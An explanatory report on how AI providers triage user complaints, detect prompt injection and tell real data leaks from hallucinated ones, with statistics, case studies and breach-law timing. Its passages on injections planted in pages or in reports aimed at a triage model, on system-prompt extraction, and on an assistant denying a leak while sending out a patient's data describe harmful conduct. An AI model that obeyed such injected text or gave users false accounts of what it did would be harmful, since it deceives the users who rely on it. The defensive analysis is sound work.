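The problem a user describes is more reliable than the user's name for it. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied posts on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum about AI assistants. When the March 2023 bug put strangers' chat titles into people's histories, some users thought someone had hacked their accounts. They were wrong about the cause, but the problem was serious. Another user might write "hacked" only because the assistant gave her the wrong train time.

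Some posts raised alarms that were probably false. One user asked whether ChatGPT was secretly reading GPS data, because it had guessed the right town. Ali and colleagues found nothing to support such claims. Another user wrote that ChatGPT had "doxxed" a stranger (published his private details) when asked to summarise a text about charisma. Those details could have come from another user's data, been memorised from training data or been invented, and only checking them could show which.

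Victims of real attacks may use much milder words. A man whose windows open when he thanks his assistant may just call it weird, and Ines only asked a question.

Bounty hunters, by contrast, tend to overstate severity because severe flaws pay more. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, complained that "every report is labeled critical", according to the Linux news site LWN. The software can keep these labels for reference, but it shouldn't rank reports by them.

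### Why most flagged reports are false

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 reports, and 100 of them describe a real security problem. A filter with 90% recall flags 90 of those. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, it produces 9,999 false alarms, and its precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

In general, if p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless reports that the filter wrongly flags, then

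precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When real cases are this rare, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. To reach 50% precision at 90% recall, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless reports. Employees who reported phishing in Lain and colleagues' study were right about two thirds of the time, so their IT department had far fewer false reports to sort through for each real one.

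At three minutes per report, an analyst would need about 500 hours to review everything the filter flagged. A second filter of the same quality would cut that to about nine hours if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

| Stage | Real reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After two independent filters | 81 | 100 | 45% |
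| After two filters, if the second wrongly passes 30% of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

Real filters are not independent. Two filters that read the user's comment will both react to the word "hacked" and overlook an attack that the user describes vaguely. Two language models may also have learned from similar text, or from examples labelled by the same people, so both can mistake a convincing invented address for a real one.

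Two filters are less likely to make the same errors if the provider gives them different evidence. One might check the comment while the other examines the trace, for example to see whether an unrequested link came from a page the assistant had opened. But each extra filter loses some real reports. In the example, the two filters discard 19 of the 100 real reports before an analyst sees them.

### What researchers have found in public feedback

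The 0.01% base rate is an assumption. To measure the real rate, a provider would have to investigate a very large random sample of its reports, and no provider seems to have published such a study. Outside researchers have worked with public posts and reviews instead.

Ali and colleagues collected about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and July 2024. They labelled 1,200 by hand and used these to train a classifier, which flagged 30,240 posts, or 1.2% of the collection, as being about security or privacy. This percentage is not a base rate for attacks, because many of the flagged posts raise general privacy concerns. The most common concern, in 43.7% of the flagged posts, was what data the platforms collect.

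They tested four models for the job:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 76% |
| RoBERTa (the one they used) | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 95% |

All four are old, and current models would probably do better, but a provider would still have to choose between precision and recall. High recall is usually better for an early step, because later steps can remove a false alarm but can't bring back a report that the software has discarded.

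The 83% precision may not hold for the full collection. Half of the hand-labelled posts contained security keywords, and 17% of them were really about security or privacy, compared with roughly 1% of the forum. The published figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless posts in the test. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 50,000 posts in the full collection, but it flagged only 30,240 in total. Ordinary posts must therefore be easier to reject than the test posts, but the test results aren't enough to estimate how many of the 30,240 are mistakes.

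Another study, *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025), looked for reports of hallucinations in about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps. A search for words such as "bot" and "answer" narrowed the reviews to 350,000, and a search for phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense" narrowed them to 20,000. A program then scored these, with extra points for negative language and low star ratings. Two researchers read the top 1,000 and confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations.

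The paper puts the share of reviews that describe a hallucination at 1.75%, or 350 of 20,000. That figure assumes that none of the 19,000 unread reviews described one. Among the 1,000 reviews that the researchers read, the share was 35%. The paper also reports a precision of 65% for the method, which conflicts with 350 confirmed reports out of 1,000. The reported recall of 78% covers only reports within those 1,000, so it leaves out any that the keyword searches had already removed.

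The method would have missed Ines. Her question contains none of the listed words for AI or for hallucinations, and it isn't angry.

None of these studies appears to have counted reports of prompt injection. In Ali and colleagues' study, some people worry about injection, for example those who want to build a chatbot for a business. The classifier puts such posts into a broader category about the security of apps that use language models. Massenon and colleagues sort their reports into seven types of hallucination, at least two of which could include injections. A quarter of the 350 reports described nonsensical or irrelevant output, and a smaller group described an assistant that suddenly changed its manner. Hidden text on a web page can cause either symptom. The researchers had reviews but no traces, so they couldn't have distinguished injections from hallucinations.

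### Sudden clusters

A filter judges each report separately. A provider can also watch for a sudden rise in one type of complaint, which may reveal an attack even if each report looks trivial on its own.

The software first has to group the reports correctly. Hossain and colleagues used a program that groups reviews by meaning and needs at least 30 similar reviews to form a group. It left 26.9% of 17,012 reviews ungrouped. In a sample of 300 reviews, its groupings matched human coding for 75% of the reviews about accounts, where people use the same few words, such as "phone" and "number". The match was 0% for privacy reviews, and the program tended to put abstract complaints like these into large groups, such as general praise. The sample probably contained few privacy reviews, so the 0% is a rough figure. The two human coders chose the same theme only 62.7% of the time.

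Language models may group reports better. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, used them to assign topics to about a million reviews. The models were right 91% of the time when the prompt included five examples and the researchers had filtered out uninformative reviews. That is encouraging for common topics, but a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss rare ones. If only 100 of a million reports describe real security problems, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate but misses all 100.

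After grouping the complaints, the provider has to decide how big a rise is suspicious. Suppose one type of complaint averages 2 a day and the reports arrive independently. The chance of exactly k reports in a day is then e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k! (the Poisson distribution). Adding this up for k from 0 to 7 gives 99.89%, so the chance of 8 or more is about 0.11%. That is rare for a single type, but a provider watching 1,000 types with the same average should expect about one false alarm a day if it treats 8 reports as suspicious.

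Raising the threshold to 10 cuts false alarms to about one every three weeks, but it also delays the detection of real attacks. If an attack adds 6 reports a day, raising the average to 8, the lower threshold catches it on about 55% of days and the higher one on about 28%.

Ali and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested whether 38 events, such as product launches and security incidents, had changed what people posted. With that many tests, some would look significant by chance, so they required stronger evidence for each. Posts about platform security still rose significantly around the March 2023 bug.

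At the illustrative rate used earlier, where 0.86% of victims report, an attack would need about 700 victims a day to produce six extra daily reports. No threshold of this kind would catch Ines's attacker, who reached at least 42 conversations and produced one known complaint.

Much smaller clusters are useful when the reports share a concrete detail. Complaints about "unrequested links" arrive every day, but it is unusual for two users to complain about the same obscure web address in one week. An analyst can check that address in minutes. An attacker can respond by using a different address for each victim. The software then has to look for something else the reports share, such as the page the assistant had read.

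The calculation also assumes that users complain independently, and often they don't. A price increase or a popular post can produce dozens of complaints in an hour, so false alarms will be more frequent than the Poisson calculation predicts. Before treating a rise in complaints as an attack, an analyst should check what the company released that day and what people were sharing online.

### When several faults overlap

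Even a real rise in complaints can be hard to explain. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs.

| Fault | Began | What users could see | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers, often several in a row for the same person | Sonnet 4 |
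| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A fault in the software that prepares the model's code for its chips | August 25–26 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so one person could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

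InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying the bugs produced a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change. Its own tests hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

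Someone who saw Thai characters in an English answer could reasonably have suspected an attack. In one of Khodayari and colleagues' tests, hidden text on a page made a model switch to German, and a complaint about that would look much the same.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, made on March 4, March 26 and April 16, 2026, that together looked like one broad decline in quality. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the company's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

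The March 26 change contained a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning after every later message. Some users complained that Claude had become forgetful. Others complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused. Software that groups complaints by symptom would have put these in separate groups.

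A provider can reduce this confusion by grouping complaints by model, product, date and server as well as by symptom. Thai characters that appear only on certain servers suggest a fault there, while those that appear whenever the assistant reads a particular page suggest an injection. But the bug that affected 16% of requests in its worst hour took weeks to find, and the pattern left by an attack on 42 conversations is much harder to see.

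### Reports written by AI

Some people invent reports, or have an AI invent them, usually in the hope of a reward. The best-known case is curl. According to the website CoClaw, its bounty programme began in April 2019, helped find 87 confirmed flaws and paid out over $100,000. By January 2026 its few maintainers were overwhelmed. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours, and 20 in the first weeks of the year.

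Stenberg had already tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The programme closed at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties tempt people to invent problems "in bad faith".

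The reports have since improved, but they still take up a lot of time. On his blog, Stenberg describes the situation since about March 2026 as "high quality chaos". Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, sees a similar pattern across the industry. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) estimates that AI has multiplied both real reports and noise by ten.

If Ellis is right, the base rate hasn't changed, but analysts have more reports to read. In the earlier example, the provider would receive ten million reports, and one filter would flag about 900 real security reports and 100,000 false positives. The precision would still be 0.9%, but an analyst would need 5,000 hours to read the flagged reports instead of 500. Ellis argues that triage teams are failing because they designed their queues never to miss anything.

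Real flaws can get lost in such a queue. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes this happening at Apple. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports the same complaint from several technology companies.

Bounty platforms now also use AI to sort the reports. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says HackerOne had a record third quarter, up 22% on the second. HackenProof, a smaller platform, handles 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of the year.

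Ordinary users get no reward for reporting a strange reply, so they have less reason to invent one. But they may ask an assistant to write the complaint, and it could expand "there was an odd link" into two pages that confidently describe a data breach. The extra text adds nothing the user saw, which is another reason to extract the symptom first.

### Coordinated false reports

People can also send false reports to influence what a provider does. If a provider blocks websites that many users report, a company could organise complaints to get a competitor's site blocked. An attacker could bury a genuine report under hundreds of similar false ones, or make the alarm less sensitive by raising the normal number of reports. For example, if he sent four fake complaints a day for several months, the average for that type of complaint would rise from 2 a day to 6. A day would then need about 15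 such complaints, instead of 8, to be roughly as unusual.

Traces are the best protection against fake reports. Someone who claims that an assistant showed a malicious link has to point to a conversation where it did. They can stage one by telling the assistant to write the link, but the trace will contain that instruction. Someone who plants an injection on a page and then reports it as a victim is harder to expose, though the page does contain an attack.

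A provider should also count how many people report a problem rather than how many reports arrive. It should give less weight to 50 accounts created on the same afternoon than to five with years of normal use. It shouldn't discard reports from new accounts, because a new customer can be a victim too. It shouldn't block a site based only on the number of complaints.

### Attacks on the triage system

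A good report of a prompt injection includes the injected text. When Ines pressed the button, her feedback could have included the hidden comment along with the conversation. If a language model sorts the reports, it is exposed to the same injection.

Having a model triage these reports is more dangerous than having it read ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections on the web fail, but those that reach a triage queue through a victim's complaint have worked on the provider's assistant at least once. If the triage system uses the same model, they may well work again. An attacker can also submit a report himself, with instructions addressed directly to the triage model.

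The simplest aim of an attacker who puts instructions for the triage model in a report would be to have the report closed as harmless. An attacker could gain far more from a model that can search other reports or send messages, because a provider's complaint queue contains other customers' conversations. The 2025 GitHub leak also began with hostile text in a problem report.

A provider can limit the damage by giving the triage model very little power. The model doesn't need the internet, email or access to any report except the one it is sorting. Its output can be limited to a fixed list of labels, such as "unrequested link" or "wrong fact", and ordinary software can reject anything else. An injection could still produce a wrong label, but it couldn't send data anywhere.

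To catch wrong labels, the provider can have one model read only the user's comment and another read only the conversation. If the comment mentions a strange link but the second model finds nothing unusual, a person should review the report. The provider can also use a simple program that flags every report where the reply contains a link from a fetched page. This will flag many harmless answers, but hidden text can't make the program ignore the rule.

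Analysts' software should show reported conversations as plain text and load no images. Otherwise, opening a report could alert the attacker to the investigation by sending a request to their server.

The provider also has to find out whether the filter is missing attacks, and a random check of rejected reports is nearly useless for this. In the earlier example, the first filter rejects about 990,000 reports, including 10 real ones. An analyst who reads 1,000 of these at random has only about a 1% chance of finding any of the 10.

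Planting known attacks works much better. If staff add 200 realistic test reports to the queue and the filter flags 180, its recall on such reports is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. Some of the test reports should contain instructions for the triage model to ignore them, and some should be as short and puzzled as Ines's. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so staff need to add new examples whenever they find a different kind during an investigation.

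## Telling a real leak from an invented one

When triage flags a complaint about a stranger's data, an analyst has to find out whether the stranger exists and how the data got onto the screen. If she dismisses a real leak, more customers' records may get out, and if she accepts an invented one, the company may shut down a working service and alarm people who were never at risk. OpenAI has dealt with one report that its reviewers dismissed too early and another that convinced an experienced researcher but contained only invented text.

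### Two reports that looked alike

*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a reply that seemed to contain another person's medical information. Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, says he was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and that the information did not come from his account or uploads. He reported it through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Reviewers treated a follow-up as a duplicate, and Uzonyi sent another report with "URGENT" in the title.

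OpenAI eventually reopened the case. It said a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the issue, rated the report P1, the top priority, and paid $2,000. Uzonyi's account appeared on Bugcrowd in August 2026.

Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data as authentic, but later in the document he states that it didn't. OpenAI acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the information was real, that it belonged to another user or that it included personal or medical data. So there was a fault, but the public record doesn't establish a leak. The P1 rating makes a leak more likely, although a company might also give a fault that rating because of what it could have exposed.

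The other report came from a researcher who publishes under the name requilence (2025). In May 2025 the researcher was using an OpenAI model to transcribe audio files close to the maximum length of 1,500 seconds. The model sometimes returned text on unrelated subjects, in various languages, instead of a transcript or an error message. Some of it read like answers to other people's questions. One output was a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan, with Cyrillic headings and calculated ratios.

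To test whether ChatGPT had invented the report, requilence asked it for the same analysis with web search off. ChatGPT replied that it had no financial statements for the company. The researcher concluded that the original report must have come from another customer's session with web search on, and reported a leak to OpenAI.

OpenAI explained in July that a bug had cut overlong audio down to an empty input. The model had then picked a random first token (a word or part of a word), a second that fitted the first, and so on until it had a complete answer. The researcher then noticed that most of the financial figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and that the ones checked against public filings didn't match. requilence withdrew the claim and apologised.

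The test with ChatGPT failed because it didn't reproduce the original situation. A model asked for real accounts may well reply that it has none, but still produce a set of accounts when it has no request to answer and a financial heading happens to come first.

A bug like this one would also fit what OpenAI has acknowledged about Uzonyi's case. In both cases, the user made an ordinary request, and a software fault produced unrelated text that looked like somebody else's. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether the text belonged to a real person.

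### Possible explanations and how to test them

Apparent leaks have at least six possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Where to look | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-user leak | The trace and other customers' records | The details match another customer's record or conversation |
| Hallucination | The same records, public sources and repeated runs | Nothing matches, and the details change from run to run |
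| Account takeover | Login history | Unfamiliar logins at the times when the strange conversations began |
| The user's own forgotten data | Memory, uploads and connected accounts | The text is already there |
| Public text | The pages the assistant opened | The same text is on one of them |
| Memorised training text | Repeated runs with no tools or memory | The same details keep returning and match a published source |

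A man asks a shop's AI assistant about his parcel and gets a stranger's name and street. To check whether the leak is real, an analyst searches the trace for that name in everything the model received. If the name is in a delivery record that the software fetched, the model didn't invent it, and the record shows whose data leaked. The analyst can confirm this in minutes without rerunning anything.

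If the name isn't in the trace, she compares the stored reply with what the man saw. A difference suggests the software delivered someone else's reply. If they match, the shop can search its customer records for the name and street together, and the provider can search other conversations from around that time for the same words. If these searches find nothing, the model probably made the address up.

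She can only say "probably" because the other customer's conversation may already have been deleted. Some providers delete temporary chats within days. She should note which records she searched and which dates they covered, so that a colleague who later reads "no match" knows what the search included.

#### Account takeover

An intruder can leave real conversations in someone else's account without any fault in the assistant. On January 29, 2024, Chase Whiteside, a ChatGPT user in Brooklyn, returned from a short break and found conversations in his history that he hadn't started. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024) describes one in which an employee struggling with a pharmacy's prescription software had pasted in several usernames and passwords. Others included an unpublished research proposal and a computer script. The conversations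 seemed to come from several unrelated people, and Ars Technica first reported them as a leak.

OpenAI disagreed. In a statement that Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024) prints in full, it said that someone had obtained Whiteside's login details and used his account. Its investigators had found that the strange conversations came from Sri Lanka, as did successful logins in the same period. A representative told Ars Technica that this fitted a known pattern, in which an outside group pools accounts and lets other people use them for free. That would explain why the conversations seemed to have different authors.

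Whiteside doubted that someone had taken over his account. His nine-character password mixed letters and symbols, he used it for only one other account, and the conversations had all appeared at once. None of this rules out a takeover, because a thief can get a strong password through a fake login page or malicious software, and Whiteside's browser may not have updated the list of conversations until he came back.

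Some of the pharmacy's support tickets dated from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Futurism suggested that they might have come from ChatGPT's training data. It seems more likely that the employee pasted in old tickets, because memorised text would normally appear inside a reply, and the leaked text appeared as whole conversations in the history list.

OpenAI's explanation is the best one available because it accounts for the time, the place and the mixture of authors. But Whiteside couldn't check it, because ChatGPT didn't let users see their recent logins at the time. It also didn't offer two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. If a provider shows people their logins, they can test this explanation themselves, possibly before they report a leak.

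The pharmacy's passwords may well have been real, so a takeover can still expose strangers' secrets. But the repair is different, because the provider has to end the intruders' sessions and have the owner change his password. It should also warn him that the intruders could read his own conversations.

#### The user's own data and public text

The information in a reported leak may be the user's own. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's emails after she has disconnected her mailbox. It may be working from copies it kept, which are enough to explain the summary if every message in it predates the disconnection. If the summary includes a later message, the assistant still has access.

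In such a case no stranger has seen the user's mail, but she may still have a valid complaint about how long the company keeps it. An analyst who closes the report as "not a leak" should pass that complaint on.

Public text can be more confusing, because every detail in it may be correct. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that people's conversations with Claude were appearing in Google's search results. These users had pressed the share button, which saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address. Many had probably meant to share the conversation with one friend or a few colleagues. The conversations soon stopped appearing in that search, but many of the links still worked for anyone who had them.

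An assistant that searches the web could open such a page and quote a stranger's real conversation. The user would see text that looks private and passes every test of authenticity, although nothing had crossed between accounts. The trace would show that the text came from the page. The provider might then want to contact the person who shared the conversation, who may not know it is public.

#### Repeated runs

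Repeated runs help most with text that has no visible source. An analyst can, for example, ask the same question 20 times from a new account, with memory, files and web search off. An invented address will usually change from one run to the next, while memorised text is more likely to come back word for word.

Checking whether the model repeats the text can also mislead, because some inventions are so typical that the model produces them again and again, such as a common surname or a telephone number in a familiar pattern. The investigator still has to look for the repeated text in a published source before calling it memorised.

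The provider can also run the request on a separate copy of the model that has no connection to customers' data. This would have worked well for requilence's transcripts. If the copy still turns an overlong audio file into business reports and half of a stranger's conversation, the output can be explained without a leak of another customer's data. If the copy behaves normally, the test proves much less, because the copy may also lack the faulty software.

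### Why the reply itself is weak evidence

A language model learns from millions of conversations, so it can write the later part of a conversation without having seen the start. Natural-sounding text therefore doesn't prove a leak, though people who report leaks often point to it. For example, requilence thought the outputs must be real because they stayed coherent, referred to earlier questions and suited their supposed readers.

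Detail is a slightly better sign, but people tend to overrate it. Uzonyi argues that a model would rarely make up names, dates, diagnostic codes and file details that fit together, so reviewers who see them should check the records. He is right that they should check, because a search takes little time and dismissing a real medical leak could be disastrous. His reason is weaker, because the financial report on the Kazakh company was also detailed, with ratios worked out from its own figures, and it was invented.

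Some details suggest that a leak was invented, such as round numbers or a postcode that doesn't match the town. Their absence is only weak evidence that the leak is real, because newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

The assistant's own explanation of where the text came from is unreliable. The assistant normally can't look up the provider's logs, so it bases its explanation on the same context that contained the strange text. If the user asks "Did you just show me another customer's data?", it may well apologize whether or not a leak occurred. A denial is no more reliable. In the Check Point demonstration described earlier, the assistant denied sharing any data while an outsider was receiving a patient's details.

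An assistant's answer can still suggest where to look. If it names a file, the analyst can check whether that file exists and whether the software opened it. The evidence is the record that the software opened the file, and she would need that record even if the assistant had said nothing.

### When a real number proves nothing

For some kinds of number, a match with a real one is poor evidence that the model got it from somewhere, though a user who recognises the number will naturally assume it did. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, which allows a billion combinations. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Story of the Social Security Number*, the agency had issued over 450 million of them by December 2008, so a random nine-digit number would have had more than a 45% chance of matching one.

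The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2025* (2025) lists how many Social Security numbers the agency issued in selected later years, from about 4.5 million in 2020 to 7.5 million in 2024. At those rates, the agency would have issued roughly 90 million more by the end of 2024, for a total of about 540 million. A random nine-digit number therefore has about a 54% chance of belonging to somebody, living or dead, so if a model makes up ten, about five will be real.

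The analyst should check whether the number belongs to the person named beside it, rather than whether the number exists. If that person has one number, a random guess has a 1 in a billion chance of matching it. Even if 50,000 Americans share the name, the guess has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching any of their numbers.

The same reasoning works for ordinary customer records. Suppose a company has 10 million customers and 500 of them share the name in the reply. Even if the model invented the name, it matches real customers. If the reply also gives a date of birth, and customers' birthdays are spread over 60 years (about 21,900 days), the chance that an invented date fits one of the 500 is roughly 500 / 21,900, or 1 in 44. If the reply also gives the last four digits of a phone number, which have 10,000 possible values, the chance that an invented date and invented digits both match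 the same customer is about 1 in 440,000.

How convincing a match is also depends on the base rate of real leaks. Suppose one in 1,000 reports of strangers' data describes a leak, the rest are inventions, and leaked details always match. We can then calculate the chance that a matching report is real by using the earlier formula for a filter's precision and replacing the false-alarm rate with the chance of an accidental match.

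| What matches | Chance that an invention matches | Chance that the leak is real |
|---|---|---|
| A Social Security number belongs to somebody | 54% | 0.2% |
| Name and date of birth belong to one customer | 1 in 44 | 4% |
| Name, date of birth and last four phone digits belong to one customer | 1 in 440,000 | 99.8% |

At this base rate, a match on name and date of birth is probably a coincidence, though it would convince most people. An analyst who checked 1,000 invented records would expect about 23 such matches.

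The multiplication works only for details that don't predict one another. A model that has written "Chicago" will probably follow it with a Chicago area code, so the area code adds almost no evidence of a leak. Social Security numbers used to have the same weakness. The first three digits depended on geography until 2011, when the Social Security Administration began assigning every digit at random, as AARP's *The 9-Digit Number That Changed America’s Identity* explains. A model could invent a number with the right opening digits for a person's home state.

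#### One matching detail

In June 2025, Barry Smethurst, in the UK, asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private person's phone number. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats this as a disclosure of personal data. The response caused a privacy problem for the number's owner, but we can't tell from the number alone how the model got it. The model could have made up a plausible number that happened to be in use. If it had also given the owner's name, coincidence would be a bad explanation.

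A name can be harder to judge than a number, because nobody knows how many plausible names there are. The game developer Klub Kofta Studio said in 2026 that Google's Gemini had revealed the name of an unreleased character that existed only in a private Google Doc. Google denied training its AI on such private documents, according to OECD's *Google AI Allegedly Leaks Private Game Content from Google Docs* (2026).

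The only evidence of a leak here is one name. Gemini could easily have guessed it if it is an ordinary word that suits the game, but a guess is much less likely if it is an odd invented word. Google's denial covers only training. Gemini can read a user's own documents in some Google products, so if the studio's account was connected, Gemini may have found the name in the studio's documents, with the studio's permission. Asking the same question many times from an unconnected account would help distinguish a guess from a leak, especially if the tester counts the wrong names as well as the right one.

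#### Several matching details

Several linked details matching a real person can rule out coincidence, but they don't by themselves show that the data leaked from another user. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi assistant gave a user a stranger's résumé with a name, phone number and work history. OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) reports that the data proved authentic and that legal action was under way.

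A real phone number matched to the right name and career is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It could still have come from a recruitment website, where people post their résumés to find work. The OECD entry describes the résumé as another user's. To confirm that, Moonshot would need to find the upload in that person's account and show how the text got into the other session.

Real details can also appear inside an invented story. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot accused a retired journalist of crimes he had only reported on, and gave his address and phone number. Nieman Lab (2024) suggests that Copilot made the accusation because the journalist had written about trials for years, so the words that most often appeared near his name were about abuse, violence and fraud.

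Each claim in the reply needs its own check. A reviewer who checked only the accusation would call the whole reply a hallucination and miss the exposed address. Checking only the address might lead the reviewer to assume that the crimes came from a genuine police file.

### Why a failed rerun doesn't rule out a leak

Uzonyi's first reviewer closed the report because the result didn't recur. That is reasonable for many software faults, but a leak may have nothing to do with what the user typed. In ChatGPT's March 2023 bug, a user saw someone else's data only if another request had been cancelled at the wrong moment on the same connection, and retyping the user's question wouldn't recreate that timing. A real leak may also fail to recur because a shared cache has expired or an engineer has already fixed the fault for another reason.

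A successful rerun can also make an invented leak look real. The transcription bug kept producing convincing text, and each new example would have looked to requilence like another leaked conversation. The rerun confirmed that something was wrong with the software, but not that the text came from anyone's real conversation.

Uzonyi therefore wants reports of strangers' personal or medical data to go to someone who can see the provider's records before anyone closes the reports as "not reproducible". This order is right because an analyst can use the records to check whether a leak was real even after the fault has vanished, though only while the provider still has them. How many reruns an analyst needs is a separate problem, and it matters more for prompt injections, where the hostile text is usually still available.

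Uzonyi also could not settle the matter from outside. He suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in a cache and a missing filter on retrieved documents, but says he ran no controlled tests to distinguish them. A reviewer who asks such a reporter for "proof of impact" is asking for evidence that only the provider has. Worse, the request could encourage the reporter to look for more of the stranger's data.

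### Checking an extracted system prompt

Users also report that an assistant has revealed its system prompt. The prompt can be invented too, because a model can imitate the way such instructions are usually written. "You are a helpful assistant for a travel company. Never discuss competitors" could be genuine, or a model on a travel website could have generated it as a plausible guess.

The operator can compare the text with its own prompt, using the version from the day of the conversation because operators revise their prompts. Serpa and colleagues avoided doubt in their tests by giving each prompt a random code that a model was almost certain not to guess. An operator can do the same with a harmless string, and if the string appears in a public post, the prompt has leaked.

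An outsider has no original prompt to compare a suspected leak with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito describe a way around this in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024). They asked for the hidden prompt in many different ways and compared the answers, which should largely agree if the model is copying a real prompt and vary if it is inventing one. They trained a separate model to estimate from this agreement whether an extracted prompt was right. In tests on prompts they already knew, the method identified correct extractions with high precision.

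Agreement between attempts is good evidence of a real leak but not proof, just as a repeated address isn't proof of memorisation. A model might invent the same instructions each time it plays a travel company's assistant. Earlier answers in a conversation can also shape later ones, so each attempt should start in a new conversation. A model may also reproduce the general instructions correctly but make up the one sentence that interests the reporter, such as an order to hide refunds from customers. That sentence has to recur in the separate attempts before anyone publishes it.

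### When the 72-hour clock starts

If the leak is real, the law may limit how long the company can take to report it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt, as JD Supra notes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a narrower duty to notify, so companies need to check which version applies.

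The deadline for notifying a breach runs from when the organisation becomes "aware" of it, and an odd complaint doesn't immediately make it aware. Under *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, an organisation is aware once it has established with a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has occurred. When an individual reports a possible breach, the organisation may carry out a short investigation to find out whether one happened, and it doesn't count as aware during that time.

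Suppose that on Thursday morning a user reports seeing a stranger's medical details, and at 3 p.m. on Friday an analyst finds the same details in another customer's file. The company then has 72 hours, until 3 p.m. on Monday, to notify the authority. It doesn't get extra time to find out which cache failed or how many other people the failure affected, but it can report what it knows by the deadline and send the rest later, with reasons for the delay.

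The law firm Wyrick Robbins warns that companies probably can't gain time by continuing to investigate after that point. According to the EDPB's separate guidance on examples, notification doesn't have to wait for a full risk assessment.

Under the guidelines, the "short" investigation should begin as soon as possible, though they don't set a number of days for it. According to the guidelines, the GDPR also requires organisations to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. So a company can't safely avoid learning of a breach by leaving complaints unread. On May 29, 2025, requilence reported the supposed leak and received only an automatic acknowledgement until July 16, 48 days later. No breach had occurred, but a report of a real one could have gone to the same mailbox.

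A shop that uses another company's model has less time to act than it may expect. Under the GDPR, the shop will usually be the *controller*, which decides why and how to use its customers' data. The model's provider may be a *processor*, which handles the data on the shop's behalf and must tell the shop about any breach. If a customer complains to the shop but the provider has the trace, the two companies need to have agreed in advance who will examine it and how quickly.

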